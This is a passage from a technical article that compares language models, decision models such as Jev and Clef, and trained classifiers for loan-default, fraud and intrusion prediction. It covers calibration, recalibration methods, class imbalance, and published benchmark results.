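Since September 2026, several developers have trained language models to return only probabilities. The first of these decision models was Jev, from TypeSafe AI. According to Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, the user sends a "state", which can be a text or a set of named values such as a loan application, and one or more questions. A question can be yes-or-no, a choice between listed options, or a score on a scale whose levels the user describes.

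Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a real request about a customer whose payouts kept failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the message and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. On a four-level scale from calm to angry, it put 0.66 on "frustrated" and returned an expected level of 2.34. If the levels are numbered from 0, the remaining 0.34 must be on "angry", since 2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34.

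*this-that-model-1.0* explains the usual design. The model processes the text once, and a final step converts its internal state into one score for each permitted option. This step also scales the scores to add up to 1, so other words get no probability. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so Jev may work differently.

TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the aim is that answers given a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time. Almeida (2026), TypeSafe's founder, says in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the result is calibrated and that ordinary language models tend to be overconfident even when asked for an estimate. These are the company's own claims. The announcement also explains "calibrated" as meaning that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which is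 a weaker property. A model whose answers are right 60% of the time at a stated 80%, and 70% of the time at a stated 95%, would have this property but fall short of the aim described in *Jev CEO*.

Two open models followed within weeks: Clef, which Cloudflare released on October 1, and Kev-27B, by the developer Jared Palmer. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) also describes a service for fine-tuning decision models on a developer's own data, and claims that Clef beats Jev on several benchmarks. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026) repeats this claim, which again comes from the model's maker. Zhang and colleagues write that Clef and Kev-27B both started from the same language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and that their developers trained them with proper scoring rules. OpenAI's Decisions API, in public beta since October 6, offers a decision model built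 on GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI does not document how it computes the probabilities, so users can judge their calibration only by testing.

Outside tests give reasons for caution about these probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and puts exactly 1.00 on one option in about three quarters of its answers. At least 99.5% of those answers would have to be correct for them to be calibrated. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on tables, the most confident quarter of the decision models' answers was right between 67% and 99% of the time, depending on the model and task, compared with 43% to 73% for the least confident quarter. The models' confidence is clearly informative, but the lower figures suggest that it is too high on some tasks.

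*TypedBench* (2026) found that the same model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another. It also tested whether using the probabilities improves decisions about the priority of support tickets, where setting a priority too low was the worse mistake. Weighting the severity of each possible mistake by its predicted probability led to worse decisions than taking the top answer for the two most accurate models, but better decisions for weaker models. The lender's 10% threshold relies on the same kind of weighting, so an accurate model with bad probabilities could cost it money.

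The training experiments in *StartLux-Decision* (2026) illustrate that a proper scoring rule does not guarantee good calibration and is not strictly required for it. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on log loss alone, which is a proper scoring rule, had a calibration error of 5.1 points. Adding terms for the usefulness of each answer reduced the error to 3.9 points and the Brier score from 0.278 to 0.271, although the combined objective is not guaranteed to be strictly proper. Calibration did not improve when the researchers rewarded answers sampled from the model instead of adjusting the probabilities directly.

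### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If a model ranks well but its probabilities are off, the lender can keep the ranking and replace the probabilities. *Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression with the model's own log-odds as the only feature:

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

The slope a makes the probabilities less extreme if it is below 1, and the constant b moves them all up or down. *Temperature scaling*, a common variant, has no b and divides the log-odds by a single number. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses temperature scaling even after training with proper scoring rules, fitting one temperature per question type on held-out data, plus a constant for yes-or-no questions.

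For the ten loans at the start, the best fit is a = 0.47 and b = −0.60. A prediction of 2% becomes 8%, 73% becomes 47% and 88% becomes 58%. The Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.19, but this overstates the improvement because the correction was fitted and tested on the same ten loans. The correction keeps the loans in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.83.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the correction never gives a higher score a lower probability. It goes through the loans in order of score and, wherever a lower-scored loan has a higher outcome than the next one, merges them and assigns the average. The ten loans end up in four groups. The lowest three get 0%, the next three 33%, the next two 50% and the top two 100%. Two defaults don't prove that every such borrower will default, so the method is risky with few labels. With thousands of labelled loans, its flexibility is an advantage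 because it can correct a curve too irregular to describe with two fitted numbers.

Platt scaling cannot undo rounding to 1.00, because a probability of exactly 1.00 has infinite log-odds, which stay infinite when multiplied by a positive number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* therefore had to evaluate Jev without temperature scaling. Isotonic regression could lower the probability of the answers rounded to 1.00, but it would still assign them all the same value.

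The correction also has to suit the question and the population. Given the results in *TypedBench*, a lender should not reuse a correction made for fraud predictions on default predictions. The constant b also becomes wrong as soon as the default rate changes.

All of this requires labels, which the lender could also use to train a classifier. Recalibration has the advantage of estimating only two numbers, while a logistic regression on 20 features estimates 21. A few dozen labelled loans may be enough for a useful correction if a fair number of them defaulted. When defaults are rare, even the constant is hard to estimate precisely. Five defaults among 100 loans are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and 50 among 1,000 with a rate from about 4% to 6.5%. But a lender with 1,000 labelled loans usually has well more than it needs to train a classifier that outperforms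 the prompted model.

If a lender has no labelled rows but knows its overall default rate, for example from its accounts, it can run the model on recent applications and choose b so that the average prediction equals that rate. On the intensive care task, the same adjustment would have removed most of GPT-4's error, bringing its Brier score from 0.219 towards the base-rate score of about 0.05. It would have helped the hospital little, because GPT-4's AUROC would still be 0.60, against 0.89 for CatBoost.

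## Rare outcomes and unbalanced classes

About one patient in twenty in that dataset went to intensive care. Card fraud is much rarer. According to *FraudBench* (2026), far less than 1% of transactions in some datasets are fraudulent, which leaves a trained model few positive cases to learn from. Trained models needed 40 or more positive cases in Lee and colleagues' hospital tests. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, collecting 40 frauds would take about 40,000 labelled payments. Hayat, Tridle and Hasan argue in *From Numbers to Narratives* (2026) that language models can help with rare classes because they have already learned something about those classes in pretraining.

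### False alarms at a base rate of 0.1%

Rarity also increases the number of false alarms for each case caught. Suppose a card network handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments. That makes 800 frauds caught and 9,990 false alarms, so only 7.4% of the flagged payments are fraudulent. In general, with a base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

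precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

At the lender's default rate of 5%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 81%. The card network needs a far lower false-positive rate to reach that level:

| False-positive rate | Frauds caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 89% |

AUROC barely reflects these differences. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the part of the curve below a rate of 1% contributes at most 0.01 to that area. Two models with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of frauds at a tolerable number of false alarms. A fraud team may therefore fix the false-positive rate and compare recall instead.

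### Weights, sampling and thresholds

A classifier trained with log loss on all million payments can give accurate probabilities, but few will be above 50%, so it will miss most of the fraud at the usual 50% threshold. The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold, based on the costs of missed fraud and false alarms or on how many alarms the staff can check.

Another remedy is a *class weight*, which multiplies the penalty for each positive case by some number w. If payments of a certain kind are fraudulent with probability q, the expected log loss is now lowest when the model predicts

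wq / (wq + 1 − q)

so the weight multiplies the odds by w. Developers often set w to the ratio of negatives to positives, which is 999 here. A score of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of 0.1%, and a threshold of 50% flags every payment that is riskier than average.

A third option is to keep every positive case but only a random share of the negatives. If the card network keeps each legitimate payment with probability k = 1%, it trains on 1,000 frauds and about 9,990 legitimate payments instead of a million rows. The scores come out too high because fraud is a hundred times more common, relative to legitimate payments, than in reality. To convert a score s back into a probability p, the network multiplies the odds by k:

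p = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

A score of 50% becomes 1.0%, 90% becomes 8.3% and 99% becomes 50%. The same formula undoes a class weight if k is 1/w.

Downsampling is a problem when the false-positive rate must be very low. At 0.01%, only about one of the 9,990 remaining legitimate payments would score above the threshold, which is far too few to set the threshold reliably. The network should instead set it on payments it has not downsampled.

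Developers can also add positive cases, either by copying real ones or by generating artificial ones. SMOTE, a common method, creates new cases between a real positive and its nearest positive neighbours. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, compared these remedies on a public table of 30,000 credit card clients, of whom 22.1% defaulted. They trained random forests on 24,000 clients and tested them on the other 6,000:

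| Remedy | F1 score for defaults |
|---|---|
| None | 0.458 |
| Class weights | 0.538 |
| Copied defaulters | 0.537 |
| Artificial defaulters from a diffusion model | 0.526 |
| Artificial defaulters from SMOTE | 0.511 |

Class weights did best and cost nothing. They probably helped mostly by lowering the effective threshold for flagging a client. With weights that balance the two classes, a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of about 22%, so the forest flags many more clients. Datta and Prahallad did not test an unweighted forest with a lower threshold, which might have done just as well.

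### Telling a prompted model the base rate

A trained classifier learns the base rate from its labelled rows. A zero-shot prompt containing one payment doesn't indicate how common fraud is, so the model has to rely on its training text. Text about card fraud probably describes far more frauds than ordinary purchases, which could make the model overestimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent.

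A few labelled examples don't solve this problem. Twenty payments drawn at random would include no fraud 98% of the time. If the developer picks ten frauds and ten legitimate payments instead, the examples in the prompt give a misleading fraud rate of 50%.

The developer could state the base rate in the prompt. By Bayes' rule, lowering it from 50% to 0.1% should divide the odds of fraud by 999 for every payment, which subtracts 6.9 from the log-odds. A payment the model would have scored at 90% should then get 0.9%.

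Tests on other tasks suggest that language models don't reliably adjust their probabilities to a stated base rate. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and varied the stated base rate. The base models shifted their log-odds by less than the change in base rate called for, and most of the post-trained models shifted theirs by more. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever coin bias the prompt stated.

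Even a perfect adjustment would leave the ranking unchanged, so the model would catch no more fraud at a given number of false alarms.

### Loan defaults

Loan defaults are common enough that false alarms are less of a problem, and the comparison depends more on how well each model ranks borrowers. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used about 396,000 loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, a fifth of which ended in default. They trained LightGBM on 80% of the loans and asked three small language models, given no examples, to estimate the probability that each remaining loan would be repaid. LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

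AlMarri and colleagues treated repaid loans as the positive class, so the PR-AUC of 0.85 to 0.91 across all the models does not show that they were good at finding defaults. A random ordering would score 0.80. If defaults were the positive class, a random ordering would score 0.20, and the models would probably score much lower too.

The 21 features included LendingClub's own risk grade for each loan, from A to G, and a finer sub-grade. The grade influenced the answers of all three language models more than any other feature, so a prompted model could rank the borrowers moderately well just by repeating LendingClub's assessment. A new lender without such grades might get worse results.

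Datta and Prahallad tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 2,000 clients from their credit card data. The prompt contained 12 labelled examples, half of them defaulters. Claude's AUROC was 0.719, against 0.790 for a random forest without class weights. But Claude found more of the defaulters (47% against 37%) and had a slightly higher F1 score (0.498 against 0.479). Datta and Prahallad conclude that the language model is strong on recall but weaker at ranking.

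Claude had higher recall than the forest because it flagged more people, about 20% of the clients compared with 12%. With class weights, the forest beat Claude on both measures, with an F1 score of 0.538 and recall of at least 0.56 on the full set of 6,000 test clients. The full set and the set of 2,000 clients overlap but are not identical. The difference doesn't seem to favour the weighted forest, since the unweighted one scored lower on the full set.

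Claude also ran without extended thinking and scored 20 clients per request, so it might do better under other conditions. On this evidence, though, a lender with thousands of labelled clients should train the forest and lower its threshold.

### Fraud in public datasets

Fraud is a harder test because the base rates are much lower. In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) tested six open-weight language models with 12 to 120 billion parameters on four datasets, using 8,000 transactions from each. They gave the models each transaction alone, then added the 20 most similar past transactions with their labels. The table shows F1 scores for fraud. The second column is the score for flagging every transaction, calculated from the base rate.

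| Dataset | Share of fraud | Flag everything | Language models, no examples | With 20 similar cases | XGBoost | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 0.17% | 0.003 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| PaySim (simulated) | 0.13% | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.09–0.73 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| IEEE-CIS | 3.5% | 0.07 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.35–0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| ccFraud (simulated) | 6.0% | 0.11 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.48–0.59 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

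Without examples, the language models did about as well as flagging everything would, and several flagged nearly everything. On PaySim, four of the six caught every fraud, with a precision that rounds to zero. Others flagged too little, such as Qwen3-14B, which caught only 5% of the fraud in IEEE-CIS. Two of the datasets have anonymised columns with names like V10, which made the task harder for the language models, but the zero-shot models were barely better on ccFraud, which has readable columns such as the credit balance and the number of foreign transactions.

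The similar cases helped a great deal, but they came from a large pool of labelled transactions, about 275,000 for the European payments. Tan and colleagues also trained a random forest to choose the ten most useful columns for the prompt. Anyone with this much labelled data could train a classifier such as TabM, which beat all the language models on all four datasets.

On PaySim, the search seems to have largely determined which frauds the language models caught. The test set contained only 13 frauds. For 11 of them, all the retrieved cases were frauds, and for the other two, none were. Every language model caught 11 of the 13 (85%), and a majority vote among the retrieved cases would have caught the same 11. The language models differed only in their false alarms. Gemma 3 12B raised about seven, while Qwen3-14B raised about 170 with the same retrieved cases in its prompt.

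XGBoost's low F1 score on ccFraud probably results from its class weight. Tan and colleagues set the weight to the ratio of negatives to positives, about 16, so at the default threshold the model would flag any transaction with a true fraud probability above 6%. It caught 92% of the fraud, but only 32% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent. A higher threshold would have reduced the false positives and might have raised its F1 score above those of the language models.

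The researchers also found that models had a higher F1 score in 10 of 12 comparisons when asked for a risk score from 1 to 5, with scores of 4 and 5 flagged, than when asked for a yes or no. Gemma 3 12B gained the most, rising from 0.26 to 0.79 on the European payments.

### Network intrusion

Security teams face the same problem with network traffic, since nearly all connections are harmless. In *From Flows to Words*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of normal connections and attacks. Without examples, several of the models gave the same answer for every connection, while XGBoost was about 95% accurate.

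The researchers then set a model's threshold to maximise its F1 score on 300 connections and tested it on another 1,700. It caught all 849 attacks but also flagged 750 of the 851 harmless connections. Its F1 score was 0.69, close to the 0.67 for flagging every connection. In a network with 1,000 attacks per million connections, the same false-positive rate would produce about 880,000 false alarms. Even a 5% rate would produce about 50,000, so high accuracy on a balanced test is weak evidence that a detector is usable.

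Language models can achieve low false-positive rates. *HIDBench* (2026) tests them on computer activity logs rather than table rows. On its easiest group of datasets, where attacks look clearly different from normal activity, frontier models averaged a false-positive rate of 0.008%, with a precision of 0.89. On noisier logs, results differed between models, and the open-weight ones were more likely to raise many false alarms.

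### Visa's payments

The study by Dou and colleagues at Visa is by far the largest of these comparisons. The models used hundreds of features to predict whether a payment belonged to the positive class, and the test payments came later than the training payments. The paper doesn't disclose what the positive class represents, the exact base rate, the number of payments, the dates or the false-positive rate at which Visa operates. It describes the positive class only as "extremely rare", though fraud is a natural guess.

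The trained models learned from the same billions of labelled payments. Four tabular foundation models instead received 800,000 payments as context, half of them positive, because no larger set fitted into one 80-gigabyte processor for all four. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, and called the result VRLLM. They measured each model's recall at Visa's undisclosed false-positive rate:

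| Model | Type | Recall | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | tabular foundation model | 3.2% | 0.082 |
| TabICLv2 | tabular foundation model | 4.0% | 0.084 |
| TabFM | tabular foundation model | 5.3% | 0.065 |
| Kumo-Tabular | tabular foundation model | 6.1% | 0.112 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 6.5% | 0.127 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 8.1% | 0.131 |
| SAINT | neural network | 7.3% | 0.140 |
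| TabTransformer | neural network | 10.7% | 0.157 |
| DCNv2 | neural network | 11.8% | 0.188 |
| Visa's production model | purpose-built | 37.5% | 0.352 |
| VRLLM | fine-tuned language model | 38.3% | 0.353 |
| Average of the last two | combination | 45.9% | 0.387 |

The test set was made for this study, so the figures are useful for comparing models but do not show how many such payments Visa catches in practice.

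The boosted trees did surprisingly badly, probably in part because of how Dou and colleagues encoded the merchants. Visa's payments involve more than 50 million merchants, and the researchers replaced each with a number. XGBoost treated these numbers as an ordered scale, so a split could only separate merchants with low numbers from those with high ones, a meaningless distinction. LightGBM can put any set of merchants on the same side of a split, and it did slightly better. The researchers did not try a common alternative, replacing each merchant with its past share of positive payments, so an experienced team could probably get better results from trees.

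The tabular foundation models had a different disadvantage, which was that their context held only 400,000 negative payments, a tiny sample of the whole. If Visa's false-positive rate were 0.01%, only about 40 of those would be the negatives that matter most, those that look most like positives.

VRLLM received each payment as 600 to 1,300 tokens of text. A processor could handle at most eight payments at a time, and at the true base rate most groups of eight would contain no positives. The researchers therefore kept all the positives and only 3 to 10 negatives for each. They then corrected the scores with an internal method and did not publish a formula.

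Merchant names were important to VRLLM's success, and it did consistently worse when the researchers replaced them with arbitrary IDs. On payments to merchants absent from the training data, VRLLM kept 82% of its usual recall, while the production model kept 68%. As with the game publishers in 高野's study, an unfamiliar name can still be informative, unlike a new ID.

VRLLM also learned base rates that a zero-shot prompt doesn't contain. The researchers tested this by changing only the product code in a payment. When they replaced a code whose training rows were 0.24% positive with one whose rows were 33% positive, the average score of actual positives rose from 0.41 to 0.84. The codes have no natural order or obvious meaning, so the model must have learned their rates from the labels.

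VRLLM gave higher scores to larger payments, although the share of positives in its training data was similar for payments of every size. The three best frontier models did the same without any training on Visa's data. Dou and colleagues suggest that this pattern came from pretraining and persisted after VRLLM was trained on Visa's data. The tests changed one field at a time, which can produce unrealistic payments, so they don't show exactly how much each field matters for real ones.

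### Why every frontier model scored zero

The zero-shot test prompted frontier models for a score from 1 to 1,000 on each of 10,000 payments, of which 1,000 were positive. Every model had zero recall at Visa's false-positive rate, even though PR-AUC improved with each model generation.

These results are compatible because recall at a very low false-positive rate depends on the few legitimate payments with the highest scores. A model can rank most payments well and still have low recall at that rate if too many legitimate ones share the top score. This is more likely when a model uses few distinct scores. GPT-6 Astra used 266 for the 10,000 payments and Claude Fable 5.1 used 114, while Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Decisions API used 40 to 49 each.

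Suppose Visa allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or nine false alarms among the 9,000 negatives, and a hypothetical model gave its highest score, 950, to 200 positives and 30 negatives. A threshold of 950 would produce 30 false alarms, which is too many. Any higher threshold would flag nothing, so recall would be zero, even though 87% of the payments with the top score are positive. Flagging a random 30% of those payments instead would catch about 60 positives with nine false alarms. Recall would be 6%, similar to XGBoost's result in the large test.

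Dou and colleagues don't report how many legitimate payments shared the top scores, so coarse scores may explain only some of the zeros. The models may also have rated a few legitimate payments as very likely to be fraud. With 9,000 legitimate payments, one false alarm is a false positive rate of 0.011%. If Visa's limit is lower than that, a single legitimate payment with the highest score is enough to reduce recall to zero. Dou and colleagues also don't report the trained models' recall on these 10,000 payments, which would have shown how severe the test was.

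Finer scores are not enough on their own to separate the classes. Perplexity-Decider-v1.2, an open decision model, derives its probabilities directly from its internal scores, but 99.9% of them lay between 0.59 and 0.69. The average was 0.61 for positive payments and 0.60 for negative ones, so the probabilities barely distinguished the two.

The three best models had average scores between 0.06 and 0.11, which Dou and colleagues interpret as good calibration to the base rate. But the 10% base rate came from how they selected the 10,000 payments, and positives are extremely rare in real traffic. If the true rate were 0.1%, an average score of 0.11 would be about a hundred times too high. Unless the prompt revealed the share of positives, the average scores were probably close to it by coincidence.

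The selection also affects PR-AUC, which rises with the share of positives. The paper describes the frontier models' values as comparable with the trained models' values, but they are comparable only if the larger test set has the same share of positives. Outside researchers cannot check this because Visa has released neither the data nor any model trained on it.

The frontier models also had no labelled payments, while the trained models had billions. Some of the frontier models' disadvantage may therefore come from missing local information, such as the rates for Visa's product codes. Adding similar past payments to the prompt, as Tan and colleagues did, would show how much of the gap this information can close.

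## Training language models on tables and combining them with trees

The prompted models that failed on Visa's payments had seen no labelled payments. The missing labels, rather than the use of a language model, could explain why they did worse than the fine-tuned Llama. If so, a language model trained on the same rows as boosted trees should do about as well as the trees.

### Fine-tuning on rows of text

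Fine-tuning starts from the same text as prompting. The lender writes out each past loan, adds the question about default and appends the known outcome, "Yes" or "No". Training treats the outcome as the next token and adjusts the weights to make it more probable. The loss for one loan is

loss = −ln p(correct answer | row and question)

The tokens that describe the row don't count towards the loss. In the earlier example, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.48, so the loss is 2.12 if the applicant defaulted and 0.73 if they repaid. This is the same log loss that boosted trees usually minimise, except that the model can also lower it by taking probability away from irrelevant tokens such as "The". To save memory, developers often train only a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*.

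Training on labels alone has a side effect. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, warn that the model tends to stop explaining its answers, since a bare label is all the loss requires. They therefore had a larger language model write an explanation for each training row. It received the correct answer, statistics for each class and 16 similar past cases. They then fine-tuned small models to produce the explanation and the label from the row alone. These are F1 scores, in percent, for Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-120B as the larger model:

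| Dataset | No examples | Statistics and similar cases in the prompt | Fine-tuned | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 57.9 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Home Credit (loan default) | 20.4 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 29.8 |
| Diabetes 130-US (hospital records) | 6.1 | 36.6 | 33.4 | 42.7 |
| OkCupid (dating profiles) | 53.6 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 58.8 |

Fine-tuning closed 38% to 75% of the gap to XGBoost. On three of the four datasets, adding the statistics and similar cases to the prompt helped about as much or more, without any training. Much of the prompted model's disadvantage therefore came from missing information about the dataset. That information has to come from labelled rows, about 40,000 for Home Credit. Some of the gain in F1 may also come from learning the base rate.

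The explanations may have hurt the fine-tuned model's performance, because the loss is averaged over every token and the label makes up only about 0.3% of the loss after a 300-token explanation. The trees also had 50 rounds of tuning on each dataset, while Liang and colleagues did not systematically tune the language models. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, beat CatBoost on OkCupid (59.7 against 58.9), but for that test the researchers had picked the explanation-writing model that gave the best results.

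### Rewarding correct answers across column orders

*TabXLLM*, first posted in October 2025 and since revised, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model reasons in its own words and receives a reward for its final answer: 1 if it is correct, 0.1 if it is wrong but in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The order of a table's columns doesn't affect the correct answer, so the researchers write each row in four column orders and sample five answers for each.

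Training makes an answer more likely if its *advantage* is positive, meaning that it earned more than the answers it is compared with. The usual method compares only answers to the same prompt. TabXLLM also compares each answer with all 20 answers for that row:

A = 0.1 × (R − μ₁) / σ₁ + 0.9 × (R − μ₂) / σ₂

R is the answer's reward, μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the five answers with the same column order, and μ₂ and σ₂ are the mean and standard deviation for all 20 answers.

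Suppose the four orders of one loan give 5, 4, 2 and 1 correct answers, and the wrong answers are all in the right format. In the first order all rewards are equal, so the first term is zero and the model would learn nothing from it under the usual method. But only 12 of the 20 answers are correct overall, so each correct answer in this order still gets an advantage of 0.73. The single correct answer in the last order gets 0.93, and the wrong answers there get −1.15. In the paper's own test, the full method was 0.078 more accurate than reinforcement learning that only shuffled the columns and used the same number of answers.

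The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way on 50 classification tables, and its mean accuracy on held-out rows was 0.8436. TabPFN scored 0.8413, CatBoost 0.8398 and XGBoost 0.8234. TabPFN was still clearly better at predicting numbers, with a normalised error of 0.124 against 0.150 for Qwen3-8B.

TabXLLM was also tested on 53 further tables that it had not been trained on. With 32 labelled examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 0.754, compared with 0.740 for CatBoost trained on 32 examples. Seven unadapted language models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, scored between 0.590 and 0.611 with the same number of examples. Without examples, TabXLLM scored 0.702. The same kind of training worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which reached only about 0.61 without examples.

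The lead over TabPFN with full training is best treated as a tie. On 15 of the 50 tables, TabXLLM and XGBoost have exactly the same accuracy. Both may be giving the most common answer every time, which would explain many of these matches. For example, both score 0.9677 on what appears to be a table of Taiwanese bankruptcies. Two unadapted models score 0.9677 and 0.0323 on the same table. These scores add up to 1, as they would if one model always predicted "no" and the other always predicted "yes".

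XGBoost also looks poorly fitted, with an accuracy of 0.667 on the easy iris table, where TabPFN scored 1.000. TabXLLM and XGBoost may also have been tested on different rows. On a small table of loan approvals, TabXLLM's accuracy corresponds to 51 correct out of 62, and XGBoost's to 85 out of 123.

A reward based only on correct answers, like this one, could cause problems for the lender. With a 5% default rate, a model would earn almost the full reward by always answering "No".

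### Boosting with adapters instead of trees

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BoostLLM*, published in May, apply gradient boosting to fine-tuning. They train five adapters in sequence, each correcting the errors that remain after the previous ones, and shrink each correction to 30%. Every adapter reads a row in two versions. One contains only the features, and the other adds the row's path through the trees of an XGBoost model, such as "income below 27,000 and at least two missed payments". These are average PR-AUCs for Qwen3-4B on nine well-known tables:

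| Labelled examples | XGBoost | Ordinary fine-tuning | BoostLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.579 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| 8 | 0.599 | 0.621 | 0.630 |
| 16 | 0.655 | 0.632 | 0.682 |
| 32 | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| 128 | 0.785 | 0.748 | 0.797 |
| 512 | 0.830 | 0.784 | 0.834 |
| All (six smaller tables) | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.830 |

Ordinary fine-tuning beat XGBoost only with four or eight training examples. BoostLLM's lead was largest at eight examples (0.031), fell to 0.004 at 512 and disappeared with the full training sets. A lender with 1,000 labelled loans would probably gain almost nothing from BoostLLM.

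BoostLLM's lead also depends on limiting XGBoost to 100 trees. When Wang and colleagues allowed 2,000 trees, XGBoost's score with 128 examples rose to 0.795, almost the same as BoostLLM's 0.797. A longer version of BoostLLM with 30 adapters, built on this stronger XGBoost model, reached 0.803.

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from training the adapters in sequence. With 128 examples, sequential training alone raised the score from 0.748 to 0.788, whereas averaging five independently trained adapters gave only 0.761. The comparison leaves out tabular foundation models, the strongest competitors at these sample sizes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the language models' training text may have included the tables.

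### Why fine-tuning doesn't vindicate prompting

A fine-tuned language model is a trained classifier, because it is fitted to labelled examples of the task. BoostLLM and XGBoost are therefore both trained classifiers, even when BoostLLM performs better. The lender would still have to collect labels, train the model and check the result, steps that prompting is supposed to avoid.

TabXLLM is harder to classify because its weights don't change when it receives 32 examples from a new table. But it had already been trained on many labelled tables, so it is more like a tabular foundation model than a general chatbot. Its 14-point lead over unadapted models given the same examples is evidence that general language training is not enough.

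These results weaken another explanation of the gap, that writing rows as text loses too much information. After training, models that read text can match trees on many classification tables, but they do less well when the target is a number. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B had a typical error of about $86,000 on California house prices, twice XGBoost's $43,000.

### Starting the trees from a language model's scores

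Jayawardhana and colleagues replace the constant at the start of gradient boosting with a language model's score for each row, so the trees learn to correct the language model's errors:

z = s × (language model's score) + sum of the trees' outputs

The scale s is chosen on held-out rows. The method is ordinary boosting when s is zero, and the trees have little effect when it is very large. Suppose the language model gives an applicant a 20% chance of default, which is a log-odds score of −1.39. With s = 0.5, the trees start from half that score, −0.69, which is a 33% chance. If they add 1.0 because this lender's borrowers with missed payments default unusually often, the final probability is 58%.

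The researchers tested this with XGBoost and Qwen2.5-72B on 16 public tables. The prompt always contained three examples, so the language model's own AUROC didn't change as the training set grew. The results for Adult and for a table about customers leaving a company (Churn) show when the combination works:

| Training rows | Adult, XGBoost | Adult, language model | Adult, combined | Churn, XGBoost | Churn, language model | Churn, combined |
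|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.687 | 0.862 | 0.806 | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| 25 | 0.785 | 0.862 | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.580 | 0.675 |
| 100 | 0.848 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.792 | 0.580 | 0.752 |
| 500 | 0.886 | 0.862 | 0.895 | 0.817 | 0.580 | 0.813 |
| All | 0.932 | 0.862 | 0.933 | 0.828 | 0.580 | 0.828 |

On Adult, the combination beat both of its parts with 100 to 500 training rows, but the language model alone did better with 10 or 25. On Churn, the language model performed poorly and made the combination worse than plain XGBoost until the training set was large. Tuning should in principle have set s close to zero there, but the smaller tests had only as many held-out rows as training rows, and ten rows are too few to show reliably whether the language model helps.

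Jayawardhana and colleagues recommend the method for tables with up to about 100 rows and meaningful column names. On larger tables, starting the trees from TabPFN's scores worked better. When they shuffled the column names in the Adult dataset, the language model still helped a little with very small training sets, perhaps because it could guess what some columns represented from their values.

### Embeddings and generated features

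A language model can also supply the inputs to a classifier, for example as *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it converts text into. The BMW study trained a classifier on the embeddings of 5,000 labelled rows. Kang and colleagues tried embeddings with far fewer labels and without training a classifier.

Their method averages the labels of the labelled rows, giving more weight to rows whose embeddings are similar to the new row's. The weight of row i is proportional to e^(−γdᵢ), where dᵢ is the angle between its embedding and the new row's. If two past loans are at angles of 0.5 and 0.7 radians from a new one, their weights are 55% and 45% when γ is 1, but 98% and 2% when γ is 20. The best γ differs from table to table, so the researchers trained a small model on other tables to choose it.

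The embeddings did worse than specialised tabular models when used directly. Embeddings of different rows tend to point in nearly the same direction, which hides the differences between them. Kang and colleagues correct this by subtracting the average embedding from each one. With both adjustments, the method was competitive with the best specialised models on 11 tables rich in names and text, but only with up to 32 labelled examples.

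Another way is to have the language model suggest new columns. For a lender, it might propose debt divided by income, which a tree can only approximate with many splits. *Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) tested this with a random forest. Its scores on seven of the tables were:

| Table | Original columns | Best of three methods without a language model | Language-model features |
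|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.854 |
| Balance | 0.917 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Bank | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| Banknote | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
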